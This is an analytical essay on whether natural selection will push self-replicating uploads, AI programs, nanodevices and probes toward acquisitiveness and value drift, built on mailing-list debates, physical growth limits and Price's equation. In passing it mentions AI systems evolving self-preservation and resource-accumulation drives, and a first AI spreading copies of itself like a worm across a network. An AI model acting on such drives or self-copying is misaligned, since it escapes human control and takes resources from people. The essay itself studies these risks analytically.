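# Resource Competition and Value Drift among Self-Replicating Artificial Agents

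## The argument that natural selection will outlast biology

Self-replicating artificial agents are minds, programs or machines that can cause copies of themselves to be made. Writers on the long-term future have mostly considered four kinds: uploads, which are working software copies of particular human brains; AI programs; molecular-scale machines, or nanodevices; and interstellar probes. Only AI programs exist so far. All four are replicators, and a replicator and all its descendants form a lineage. Copying software takes far less time than raising a person, so these populations could grow much faster than the supply of hardware, energy and matter they depend on. From the 1990s onwards, a number of economists, philosophers and programmers concluded that natural selection would therefore continue after biology had stopped mattering, and that it would favour agents who cared about acquiring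 resources and copying themselves over agents who cared about anything else.

Selection is a change in a population's makeup that occurs because some heritable types leave more copies, or come to hold more resources, than others. Value drift is a change over time in the values that guide how a population uses its resources. It can happen because agents change their minds or because lineages alter what they pass on. It can also happen when every agent keeps its values, if agents with one set of values come to own more than agents with another. Most of the argument concerns this last possibility.

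### The dispute between Metzger and Yudkowsky

Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, were debating this argument in 2000. Brent Allsop suggested that competition is the rule only until some being becomes intelligent enough to progress on purpose. After that, he thought, everyone would communicate and share, since one party's growth benefits the rest. James Rogers (2000) replied in the thread *Why would AI want to be friendly?* that intelligent, self-directed entities would compete as fiercely as before. A day later, Christian Weisgerber (2000) supported this view by arguing that replicating agents, mutation and limited resources together produce evolution automatically, which he considered a matter of math rather than a law of physics.

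The computer scientist Perry Metzger made the same claim on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. He wrote that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation", because there is always selection pressure when resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, replied that those conditions are not enough. Metzger (2004) answered him point by point on 4 January, under the subject line *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*.

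According to Yudkowsky, selection becomes noticeable only when resources are limited, deaths are frequent enough to free those resources, and there are competing types with heritable characteristics. Those characteristics and reproductive success must both vary substantially, the two must be correlated, and all these conditions must hold for many generations.

Metzger answered the point about deaths by citing single-celled species that evolve despite having no appreciable limit on their lifespan. The example is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium that never ages can still starve or be eaten, which frees its place for another. Selection depends on turnover, the rate at which existing agents die or lose their resources and so make room for new ones, and turnover might be very low among well-defended programs with backups. Metzger also expected death to remain frequent, "especially when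 less prepared entities meet more prepared ones".

Metzger thought that a little initial variation would be enough, since even differences in experience could give some entities an advantage. He argued that the advantages could be small because they compound like interest, but this compounding is slow. If a type starts as one agent in a thousand and leaves one per cent more copies per generation than its rivals, it needs about 690 generations to reach half the population. After twelve generations, its share has grown from 0.1 per cent to about 0.11. Yet on the requirement for many generations, Metzger answered that half a dozen to a dozen can be plenty, and cited the Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals. Those breeders let only the tamest animals reproduce, which gave tameness a large advantage. His two replies show that selection can work on small differences over many generations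 or on large differences over a few, but not that it can work on small differences over a few generations.

Metzger considered the correlation between characteristics and fitness a lesser worry in a future where entities design their descendants instead of waiting for blind mutation. Designers who want their descendants to win resources will build in whatever helps, making the correlation stronger than it ever was in nature, but designers with other aims, and the means to hold their descendants to them, could weaken it. People disagree about the same question today. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be Darwinian to different degrees, and is less so the more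 that intelligent agents direct it from above.

Yudkowsky also argued that selection uses up the variation it depends on, and that intelligence optimises far faster. Metzger was not persuaded, pointing to the billions of species and to companies, societies and investment strategies that evolve without genetic material. He accepted that intelligence would guide much of the change to come, but thought competition over limited resources would still temper it.

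Yudkowsky and Metzger disagree partly because they mean different things by selection. Cumulative selection is repeated over many generations, so that each round builds on the last and can produce complex new traits. One-step selection only spreads a type that already exists. Yudkowsky's conditions are for cumulative selection, as he made clear when he returned to the dispute in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) and asked how much selection there would be. Metzger's "selection pressure" covers both kinds. A population's values could drift a long way by one-step selection alone, provided a few strongly acquisitive agents are there at the start.

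Metzger does not mention property or moral norms in his message, either in his own words or in the lines he quotes from Yudkowsky. His remark about the less prepared meeting the more prepared suggests a world where the strong take what they want, but the companies and investment strategies in his examples compete under the protection of courts and contracts. He does not ask whether selection under law would be enough to support his conclusion.

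### The four kinds of replicator

An upload copies itself by writing the file that encodes its mind onto another computer and starting it up. The copy is an adult from its first moment, with all the skills and memories of the original. It needs computer hardware and electricity for power and cooling, and it must pay whatever rent the machine's owner charges. In a 1994 essay, the economist Robin Hanson, who calls an upload an "em", worked out what such copying would do to wages.

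AI programs copy themselves in the same way and use the same resources, though they aren't based on any particular person. A passage quoted in another message of the 2000 thread describes the first AI in a network spreading altered copies of itself like a worm. Because copying a program is much faster than adding a computer to the network, computers immediately become scarce. A contributor replying to Eugene Leitl in the same thread made the general point that programs copy at computer speed, while people or machines gather matter and energy at the speed of the physical world.

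A self-replicating nanodevice would follow stored instructions to build copies of itself from atoms, and would pass the instructions on to each copy. It would need raw material and power. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which the devices run on sunlight and take carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air.

An interstellar probe would travel to another star, mine the planets or asteroids there, build more probes and send them on. Each copy would require matter and a great deal of energy for the launch. Probes would spend most of the time between generations travelling, so they would be by far the slowest of the four to multiply. They would also be the only ones that regularly arrive at places nobody owns.

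Uploads and AI programs can copy themselves only onto existing machines, and in an orderly society the owners of those machines can refuse. Nanodevices and probes build their own bodies from materials they find. A rule that every new program must pay for its computer might therefore limit the growth of an upload population quite well but do nothing to stop a probe at a distant star from copying itself.

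### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument itself can be set out in five steps.

1. Copying can outrun resources.
2. Types differ and pass on their differences.
3. The differences affect how many copies they leave or what resources they hold.
4. This goes on long enough to matter.
5. Property, norms and government do not stop it.

On this argument, values dwindle if acting on them uses up energy, material or working time that the agent could have put into copying itself or acquiring more resources. An upload that spends its evenings writing poetry nobody pays for has such a value, but one that enjoys profitable work above all else does not.

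Premises 1 to 3 are ordinary biology. *Ridley, Chapter 4*, a set of course notes on Mark Ridley's evolution textbook, gives four conditions for natural selection: reproduction, heredity, variation in traits, and variation in fitness that depends on those traits. The notes add finite resources and excess reproduction, meaning more than one offspring per parent.

If agents copy themselves faster than resources grow, the average agent's income falls with each round of copying until it reaches subsistence, where it just covers the hardware, energy and material the agent needs to keep running. An agent far above subsistence can spend some of its income on writing poetry and still survive, but for an agent at subsistence, even a small expense of this kind may be fatal.

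Premise 2 depends on copying fidelity, the probability that a copy and the instructions it passes on are identical to the original. High fidelity preserves existing differences, but perfect fidelity also prevents new ones, so selection can act only on the types present at the start. If those types were all alike, selection would have nothing to act on. Dan Clemmensen suggested that superintelligent beings might all conclude that star travel is not worthwhile. Robin Hanson (1996), in the thread *Darwinian Extropy*, replied that this would require a plausible process that made all of them converge on a preference with almost no weight on long-term returns. His objection is reasonable, since a few exceptions would give selection enough variation to act on.

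For premise 3, it matters a good deal whether one counts agents or resources. *Transcend Or Die*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, claims that if 99 per cent of a species gives up the biological race, that majority will soon be a minority of one per cent. If the 99 per cent hold their numbers steady while the rest keep doubling, the reversal takes a little over 13 doublings. The whole population is then 99 times as large, and needs 99 times the resources if everyone is to live as before. Now suppose that there are no new resources and that the majority keeps what it owns. The expanding lineage can still raise its headcount share (its fraction of all agents) to 99 per cent by splitting its holdings among thousands of copies, so long as each stays above subsistence, but its resource share (its fraction of all resources) stays at one per cent. If resources determine what happens in the world,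 the expansion has changed very little.

What counts as "long enough" in premise 4 depends on whether selection is spreading an existing type or building a complex new trait. Thirteen doublings will make a rare type dominant where there is room to grow, but building a complex new trait by cumulative selection takes far longer. A population could therefore be safe from the evolution of new drives and still lose its old values to a type that was present from the start.

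Biologists do not need premise 5, because bacteria have no laws, but any argument about a civilised future depends mostly on it. In a discussion on SL4 of an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Michael Wilson (2004) imagined a governing power that stops agents from doing nasty things to each other. He thought meaningful competition would persist under it unless it separated minds with subjective experience from minds without, but he gave little argument for this. The competition he had in mind could most obviously occur in lawful trade, where some agents grow rich faster than others without robbing anyone, or at the frontier, beyond which resources have no owner yet and there is no property to protect. A reader of *Transcend Or Die* commented that a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could cancel the drive to expand. If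 such a power both could and would restrain copying and expansion, premise 5 would be false.

### Three ways for a value to lose

"Dwindle" is vague, and writers on the subject shift between three outcomes that require different evidence. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two of them and mentions the third in passing. He calls the agents at risk "eudaemonic", meaning that they spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, art or play.

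Eudaemonic agents may die out if their competitors gradually acquire what they own until they have nothing left to live on, which is how one species usually displaces another. The eudaemonic agents would have to lose their holdings through theft, war, unfavourable laws or bad bargains. Slower growth alone will not eliminate them as long as their income covers their running costs.

Eudaemonic agents may instead survive with a shrinking share. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic one spends freely and grows by one per cent a year while its rival reinvests everything and grows by two. After 500 years the eudaemonic lineage is about 145 times as rich as when it started but owns only 0.7 per cent of the total. Bostrom calls this a disaster even if no one takes anything from the eudaemonic agents, because their competitors have used up space, sunlight and matter that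 could have served better purposes. But he also grants that agents with no inner life, such as property-owning robots, could do good on balance if they enlarged the total while reducing the eudaemonic fraction. These remarks are compatible because, on his view, a falling share is bad to the extent that the rival lineage takes what the eudaemonic one would otherwise have had, an amount that is often hard to estimate.

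Competition could also lead every agent to suppress values that put it at a disadvantage, even if none died or lost property. An upload who loved poetry, for example, might keep the same savings but never write a line. Bostrom raises this possibility for the survivors of a long struggle over resources, and he adds that groups who foresee defeat might cut back on such activities before any competitor has overtaken them. Counting agents or recording their property would not reveal this change. Unlike extinction, suppression may be reversible. An agent that kept its inclinations could act on them again if the pressure eased, provided it had not edited them out of itself or its copies.

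## Exponential copying against the growth of resources

Premise 1, that copying can outpace the growth of resources, is easiest to test on a nanodevice, because each copy uses a definite amount of matter. Suppose a device weighs 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and it and all its copies each build another copy every 1,000 seconds. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kg, or 6 × 10⁴² times as much as the device. Doubling 142 times multiplies the original mass by roughly that number, so after 142,000 seconds, or about 40 hours, the devices would weigh about as much as the Earth.

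The doubling time in this example comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his 1986 description of a replicator with a billion atoms that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Drexler calculated that one device would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, and that together they would weigh a ton in less than a day. The starting mass hardly matters, since a device a million times heavier would reach the mass of the Earth only five and a half hours sooner. The result depends on the devices continuing to double every 1,000 seconds, which they cannot do.

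### Energy, heat and transport

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculates how quickly runaway devices could turn the living things on Earth into copies of themselves. The simplest device it considers has 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one such device and its copies could use up all the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours.

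Distance would slow the devices only a little. Wind carries small particles at about ten metres a second, so devices released at a single place would need about a month to cover the planet. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut this to six hours. Shortages of particular elements might slow them more. The designs that Freitas examined contain far more sulphur than living things or rocks do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long.

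Energy is a harder limit. Living matter stores about ten times as much energy per square metre of land as sunlight delivers in a working day, so devices that ate plants would have plenty at first. But all the living things on Earth weigh less than a billionth of what the planet weighs, so the last 30 of the 142 doublings would have to happen in material with almost no energy. The natural radioactivity of rock yields less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while current designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre.

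Waste heat is the tightest limit on growth. Freitas estimates that building a kilogram of devices releases about 100 million joules. At a given temperature, the Earth can radiate heat into space only at a limited rate, so the devices can add only a limited mass per second, however many of them there are. Once they reach this limit, their mass grows by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the average surface temperature is to stay below 27 °C, devices that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach the limit when they weigh about a hundred-thousandth as much as all living matter. The 17 or so doublings they still need to match the mass of living matter then take about seven months, instead of less than half an hour.

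The same reasoning rules out converting the Earth in 40 hours. Turning the whole planet into devices would release about 6 × 10³² joules. At 27 °C the Earth can radiate some 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun, so the heat would take around 360 million years to escape. If the devices could work at 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), it would still take nearly 700,000 years. A larger surface area or more efficient devices would shorten these times, but no plausible change would reduce them to 40 hours.

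Freitas asked whether people could detect runaway devices in time to stop them, and he concluded that a watchful authority could, because fast copying produces so much heat. The limits he describes do not refute premise 1, because sulphur, usable energy and the capacity to shed heat are all resources, and in his calculations the devices run short of them because they copy so fast.

AI programs and uploads would run short of resources even sooner. If each copy of a program takes a minute to copy itself onto another machine, 20 doublings fill a million computers in 20 minutes. After that, the population can grow only as fast as factories build computers.

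Factories might copy themselves too, which supports a much more hopeful view. In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted self-reproducing machines that would build cities and power stations. He thought they could make resources grow so fast that economic constraints would no longer dominate how people live. He could be right as long as there is spare matter and energy to build with and the population grows more slowly than the factories. Humans would probably reproduce slowly enough, but uploads free to copy themselves might not.

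### What expansion into space can add

If the Earth is too small, replicators might look for resources elsewhere. Suppose a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, through space in which matter is evenly distributed. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius ct, with a volume of

V = (4/3)πc³t³.

The volume it adds per year is

dV/dt = 4πc³t².

Dividing the second expression by the first gives a proportional growth rate of 3/t. Resources grow by 3 per cent a year after 100 years, by 0.3 per cent after 1,000, and by 0.0003 per cent after a million. No real civilisation could do better, because nothing travels faster than light.

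Bostrom mentions this bound in a footnote, writing that resources would increase "at a rate of ~ t²". That is the amount added each year, so the total grows as t³. Anders Sandberg (1996) had pointed out this cubic growth eight years earlier, in the Extropians thread *accept no limits*. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as faster-than-light travel or an empire linked by wormholes, but noted that nobody knows whether they are possible.

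Any steady exponential growth eventually overtakes resources that grow as t³. If a population grows by only 1 per cent a year, each agent's share of resources rises for the first 300 years and then falls. By about year 670 the share is back to where it was in year 100, and by year 2,000 it is less than a twenty-thousandth of its year 100 level. If the population doubled every day, each agent's share would start to fall after about four days. Even that estimate is too generous, because matter in space is not evenly distributed, and the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away.

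Interstellar probes would take longer to reach the limit because they multiply slowly. Freitas and Merkle plot a population of probes that multiplies by about 2.7 every 500 years and spreads outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. At first there are more stars within reach than probes, so growth is exponential. If stars are as common everywhere as they are near the Sun, the number of probes catches up with the number of stars within reach after about 8,000 years, at nearly nine million. From then on, the population can grow only in proportion to the cube of time.

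Even t³ growth cannot go on forever. In the standard cosmological model, the expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies are passing out of reach of anything that leaves here, including light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still affect the "affectable universe". Its radius is 16.5 billion light years, and it contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025).

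*A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives a formula in which a craft's final range is proportional to its speed. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could therefore reach only an eighth of the affectable volume.

Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the galaxies in our own group will be cut off from all others, leaving their inhabitants no new resources to find. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on what advanced civilisations might do in the very distant future, treats this as one of the main constraints on them and says they probably could not change the rate at which space expands. Ord cautions that the standard cosmological model may be wrong. If the expansion of space stopped accelerating, his cap on resources might disappear, but resources would still grow no faster than t³.

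The cap is very high, but a population growing exponentially would reach it in surprisingly few doublings. The affectable universe contains something like 10²¹ stars. A population that could use all of them at once would have room for about 70 more doublings than one confined to the solar system, or 70 years' growth at one doubling a year.

### How far technology can stretch a fixed stock

Better technology can support more agents with the same matter and energy. An upload that needs a thousand watts today might need one watt after a century of engineering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to perform 10⁵¹ operations per second, forty orders of magnitude more than the computers of his day. If performance doubled every two years, engineers would reach that limit in about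 250 years, though Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that progress could continue for so long.

Forty orders of magnitude is about 133 doublings. A population that doubled every day would use up the whole improvement in less than five months, even if engineers could deliver it that quickly. Technology can keep agents above subsistence only as long as it reduces the resources each agent needs at least as fast as the population grows. Good ideas may improve an agent's life without limit, but the agent will always need some energy to run.

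### Why Malthus was wrong about people and might be right about uploads

Thomas Malthus made a similar argument around 1800. He argued that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, whose competition for work would push wages back down. But average incomes rose enormously over the next two centuries, even as the population grew. A sceptic might reasonably ask why the argument would hold for software.

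Bostrom argues that incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and that two human traits made this possible. First, humans reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and a child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Second, most people do not particularly want as many descendants as possible. If they did, he remarks, men would donate as much sperm as they could to sperm banks. People in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any additional children alive.

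Bostrom calls this situation an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Our desires evolved in circumstances where wanting sex and caring for children was enough to produce plenty of offspring. Contraception has changed those circumstances too recently for our desires to have adapted. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would gradually evolve a stronger wish for children or an aversion to birth control. Cultural change might have the same effect sooner. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control and whose women have nine children on average.

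If every couple had nine children, as the Hutterites did, and those children survived to do the same, the population would grow by 5 or 6 per cent a year, well above the 3 per cent or so at which the world economy has grown in recent decades. Human biology therefore does not rule out a return to Malthus's world. We have stayed out of it largely because most people want small families.

Biology would no longer slow the reproduction of uploads, since each copy could immediately copy itself. Bostrom thinks an upload population might double in days or less.

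It is less obvious that uploads would lose the other brake. An upload of someone who never wanted children might not want copies either, and most uploads might feel the same. But their restraint would not hold down the total if a few others felt differently. Bostrom considers it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload if they could and make many copies of themselves. One such person among a billion would need only 30 doublings to produce as many copies as there were other people, which takes a month at one doubling a day. A human family with the same ambition would need centuries. Bostrom's argument therefore requires only that someone wants to make copies, that the copies share this desire, and that nobody stops them.

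Limiting the number of copies each replicator can make would stop runaway growth only if the limit were very strict. Freitas and Merkle discuss a scheme in which each device makes two copies and then stops for good. After two rounds there are seven devices, compared with nine if the original device had made another two copies in the second round. The population still grows exponentially, because each generation is twice as large as the one before. To prevent this, designers would have to allow each device only one copy or fix the number of generations in advance.

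### A guaranteed income with unlimited copying

Bostrom argues that if a rich society tried to prevent poverty among uploads by paying each of them enough to live on, but also allowed unlimited copying, the scheme would very quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

Suppose the payments start at a millionth of economic output and the number of uploads claiming them doubles every day. Twenty doublings multiply the cost by a million, so if the economy does not grow, the payments take up all of its output after 20 days. If the economy doubles every month, which is far faster than any economy has ever grown, the scheme still fails on the twenty-first day. In general, if the number of claimants doubles every T days and the economy doubles every G days, the scheme can last only if T is at least as long as G.

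A shortage of computers would eventually stop the number of uploads from doubling every day, but it would also force a government to break any promise of an income that covers every copy's running costs. Such an income is in effect a promise of computer time, which the government could not keep once there were more copies than the available machines could run, even if it had plenty of money.

The guarantee fails because it separates the decision to copy from the cost of copying. Without the guarantee, those who make copies must support them, or the copies must support themselves by competing for work at falling wages. Eventually nobody can afford another copy. With the guarantee, copiers can make everybody else pay until the money runs out. Bostrom expects average income to end up near subsistence in either case if society doesn't limit reproduction.

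His argument does not show that a guaranteed income for uploads is impossible. A government could pay a fixed sum to each original person and let them divide it among their copies. If someone made a thousand copies, the total cost would stay the same, but each copy would receive a thousandth as much. Alternatively, the government could require anyone who makes a copy to set aside enough money to support it. Both rules would protect the budget by making copiers bear the cost, but neither would give every possible copy a decent income.

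### The growth phase and the full phase

Ecologists often describe growth towards a limit with the logistic equation, which Freitas and Merkle apply to machines:

dN/dt = RN(1 − N/K).

N is the number of replicators, R is their maximum growth rate, and K is the number the environment can support. While N is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially. As N approaches K, the term falls towards zero and growth stops. The population therefore goes through a growth phase, when there are unused resources for new copies, and then a full phase, when there are none.

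For fast copiers the growth phase is short, and it ends with little warning. A steadily doubling population uses only about a tenth of one per cent of its environment's resources ten doublings before it fills that environment. If it doubled every day, it would still look harmless ten days before the growth phase ended. The full phase that follows could last as long as the population's energy supply, which might be billions of years around a star like the Sun.

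A civilisation expanding through space could be in both phases at once. At the frontier, probes might still race one another to unclaimed stars, while the systems behind it had long been full. Since the whole civilisation expands by only 3/t a year, nearly all its inhabitants would eventually live in places that were already full.

Different traits can succeed in the two phases. Freitas and Merkle borrow the ecologists' distinction between r-selection and K-selection, named after the growth rate and the capacity in the logistic equation. With plenty of room, the best strategy is to produce as many offspring as possible and put few resources into each. In a crowded environment, it is better to produce a few well-equipped offspring that use resources efficiently. A lineage that did very well in the first month might therefore do badly over the following million years.

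None of this shows that one lineage must displace another. A thousand lineages with different values could start out equal, double every day until every agent is at subsistence, and then all stop copying, with no deaths. Each lineage would still have a thousandth of the agents and a thousandth of the resources. Scarcity would have made every agent very poor, but selection would not have favoured any lineage.

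Selection occurs during the growth phase only if some lineages multiply faster than others. If two lineages start at equal size and one doubles every day while the other doubles every two days, the first will outnumber the second 1,024 to 1 after 20 days. Once all resources are in use, a lineage can grow without lowering its members' standard of living only if others give up resources. How much the mix of lineages changes after that depends on turnover.

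## What natural selection requires

How much a population changes during its growth phase depends on how much faster some lineages multiply than others and how closely the copies resemble the originals. Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* uses an equation from population genetics to measure the selection pressure that Metzger had predicted.

### Price's equation

George Price, an American who took up genetics late in life, published the equation in 1970. In its simplest form it is

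Δz̄ = cov(vᵢ, zᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the amount of some trait that agent i has, such as the fraction of its income that it spends on making copies. The trait's population average is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. Agent i's relative fitness, vᵢ, is the number of copies it leaves (wᵢ) divided by the population average (w̄). An agent that survives into the next generation counts as one of its own copies. The covariance, cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

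Suppose half the agents in a population are keen copiers, with z = 1, and half are reluctant ones, with z = 0. The average of z, written z̄, is then the keen agents' share of the population, 0.5. If keen agents leave 1.03 copies for every one that reluctant agents leave, the average is 1.015, and a keen agent's relative fitness, v, is 1.03/1.015, or 1.0148. The product of v and z is 1.0148 for each keen agent and 0 for each reluctant one, which averages 0.5074. The average of v is always 1, so the product of the two averages is 0.5. The covariance of v and z is the difference, 0.0074, so the keen agents' share rises by 0.74 percentage points in one generation, from 50 to 50.74 per cent.

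The same 3 per cent advantage raises a type's share far more slowly when the type is rare. If only one agent in a thousand is keen, the keen agents' share rises by about 0.003 percentage points in a generation, because selection depends on differences between agents and nearly all of them are alike.

Because the equation uses relative fitness, a trait that helps everybody equally does not spread. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. Rivals without the gene also survive, so it becomes no more common. Similarly, if an upload gave away a more efficient way of running minds, everyone could run more copies, but the inventor's lineage would grow no faster than the others. Selection does not favour such generosity, and it acts against it only if the giver replicates less as a result.

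The simple form assumes that copies have the same trait as the original, on average. When they do not, the equation needs a second term:

Δz̄ = cov(vᵢ, zᵢ) + mean(vᵢΔzᵢ),

where Δzᵢ is the difference between the average trait of agent i's copies and the trait of agent i itself. Suppose that 2 per cent of the keen agents' copies turn out reluctant. The second term is then about −0.0101, which more than cancels the 0.0074 from selection, and the keen agents' share falls by 0.28 percentage points even though they leave more copies. A small but steady bias in copying can therefore outweigh a small advantage in reproduction.

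The equation also works for resource shares. In that case, i refers to units of wealth instead of agents, and w is the factor by which a unit's owner makes it grow. For the two lineages that began with equal wealth and grew by 1 and 2 per cent a year, the faster one's share of their combined wealth rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, even if no agent dies or copies itself.

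### When small changes add up

Price's equation gives the change in a single generation. Yudkowsky asked when such changes would add up to something complex, like an eye or a new instinct. His 2007 list keeps the conditions he had put to Metzger, chiefly that variation must stay correlated with reproduction for many generations. He spells out two of them: inheritance must remain accurate over all those generations, and births must be frequent enough that newcomers make up a significant fraction of the breeding population.

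Inheritance has to last for many generations because the parts of a complex trait usually arrive one at a time. A gene that is useful only in combination with another cannot spread until the other is common. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, which matches the textbook estimate for a population of 100,000. Ten genes that each depended on the one before would need more than 7,000 generations, even if every mutation appeared as soon as it could be useful. Most useful mutations disappear by chance while they have only a few carriers. A new gene with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population.

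A population can also meet the basic conditions for selection and still stop producing anything new. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that these conditions allow a limited kind of evolution but not an open-ended one. According to the paper, computer simulations of evolution reach a point where running them longer brings diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky tests his conditions on stars, corporations and nanodevices. Stars that explode soon after forming are missing from the night sky, so the stars we see are more durable than the average star that ever formed. But this is only one round of selection. A long-lived star does not make later stars live longer, so astronomers should not expect to find complex mechanisms for prolonging a star's life. A commenter on the post objected that stars do pass something on, since later stars contain heavy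 elements made by earlier ones. This is true, but those elements mix with gas from elsewhere, so no star inherits the traits of a particular parent.

Corporations come closer to meeting these requirements, since they compete for limited resources, sometimes die and occasionally produce offspring by spinning off part of the business. Yudkowsky objects that a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because a company's character depends largely on its senior staff, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a company's great-great-grandchildren are no more like it than any other company is, the effects of selection can accumulate over four generations at most. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, so a gene can last for millions of generations.

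He concludes that people design the complex features of companies, and that selection adds only a little. He measures selection in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If half the companies in an industry go bankrupt and the better half survive, that round of selection provides one bit. Ten such rounds would provide ten bits, but specifying a complex way of running a business takes hundreds.

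Several commenters thought he had chosen the wrong unit. Companies copy one another's ideas without having offspring, and one commenter cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans as the unit that evolves. Another doubted that business plans copy accurately enough, since concepts blur as they pass from one mind to another.

Yudkowsky's objection would be much weaker for a company run by uploads. Each subsidiary could begin with an exact copy of the whole management team, including its memories and habits, so the problem of poor resemblance would largely disappear. Such firms might inherit a business culture almost as accurately as bacteria inherit genes. They would still need many rounds of growth and failure to evolve anything complex.

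### A device that copies itself slightly faster

Nanodevices could inherit their instructions very accurately, but Yudkowsky thinks they would have too little variation to evolve. He approves of a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the instructions so that a single altered bit would scramble all of them. Hardware errors might still pass from one device to the next, as when a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom builds another arm with the same fault. Yudkowsky supposes that such a fault happens to help, because the device needs one atom fewer and copies itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000.

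In T seconds, an ordinary lineage doubles T/1,000 times and the faulty one doubles T/999.99999 times. The difference is

T × (1/999.99999 − 1/1,000) ≈ T × 10⁻¹¹ doublings.

For the faulty lineage to double in size relative to the rest, T must be 10¹¹ seconds, which is about 3,200 years or 10⁸ generations.

The growth phase is far too short for this. As calculated in the previous section, the descendants of a single nanodevice reach the mass of the Earth in about 142 doublings. Even if a replicator could be a single atom, the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe would run out after 266 doublings. By then the faulty lineage's odds would have improved by about two parts in a million.

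A larger improvement could matter. If a fault cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 900, the faulty lineage would double relative to the others every nine of their generations. If the fault first appeared after 20 generations, in one device among a million, its lineage would make up about 1 per cent of the devices by the time they matched the mass of the Earth. A device with the same advantage that had been there from the start would by then have over 50,000 times as many descendants as an ordinary rival. Yudkowsky's example is convincing because he chose a tiny difference. That choice is reasonable, since a chance fault that leaves the instructions unchanged is unlikely to make a well-designed machine much better. Deliberate redesign, however, might well save 100 seconds.

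### Turnover in a full world

Once the devices have used up their raw material, a new one can be built only from the atoms of an old one, so further selection depends on old devices being replaced. Yudkowsky counts generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created, so replacing a tenth of the population counts as a tenth of a generation. Diamond is more stable than protein, and devices made of it might need little more than repairs after an occasional asteroid strike. He suggests that less than one generation might pass between the time the devices consume the Earth and the death of the Sun.

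Low turnover slows the spread of any type with a reproductive advantage. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents die each year, and that one type is 3 per cent better than its rivals at filling the vacancies. The ratio of its numbers to theirs grows by only 0.03 per cent a year and takes about 2,300 years to double. If the population needed five billion years to replace itself once, doubling would take more than 100 billion years.

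But the agents' durability alone does not determine how much turnover there will be. On a planet covered with devices, one that can take its neighbours apart has a plentiful supply of carbon, and by attacking them it makes room for its own copies. Yudkowsky's unchanging world requires that no such device exist, or that the others be able to resist it. Metzger had assumed the opposite when he expected less prepared entities to meet more prepared ones.

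Software can also have high turnover on durable hardware. Replacing one program with another on the same computer is a death and a birth that use no new matter. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post was more worried about evolution in the software of nanodevices than in their hardware, because software copies itself quickly and accurately. Among uploads and AI programs, turnover depends on how often one agent loses its computer to another. It occurs when an agent can't pay the rent and a better-paid agent takes its place, but not when an agent moves to a new machine because its old one wore out.

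### Selection in a single step

Nick Bostrom gave the strongest reply to Yudkowsky in a comment on the post. He agreed that Yudkowsky's conditions might be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but pointed out that selection can have important results without creating new complex structure. His example is a population of nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit switches copying off. A mutation in one device leaves its offspring without a working circuit, so they keep copying themselves after the others have stopped.

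Suppose a million devices have switched off and one, whose switch is defective, has not. If the defective device doubles every 1,000 seconds, its descendants will outnumber the rest in less than six hours, and by more than a thousand to one three hours later. The difference in fitness in Price's equation is very large, because each defective device becomes two while each of the others remains one. When the two types are equally common, a single generation raises the defective type's share by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 0.74 in the earlier example. The mutation can also be simple, since a single error may be enough to break a switch.

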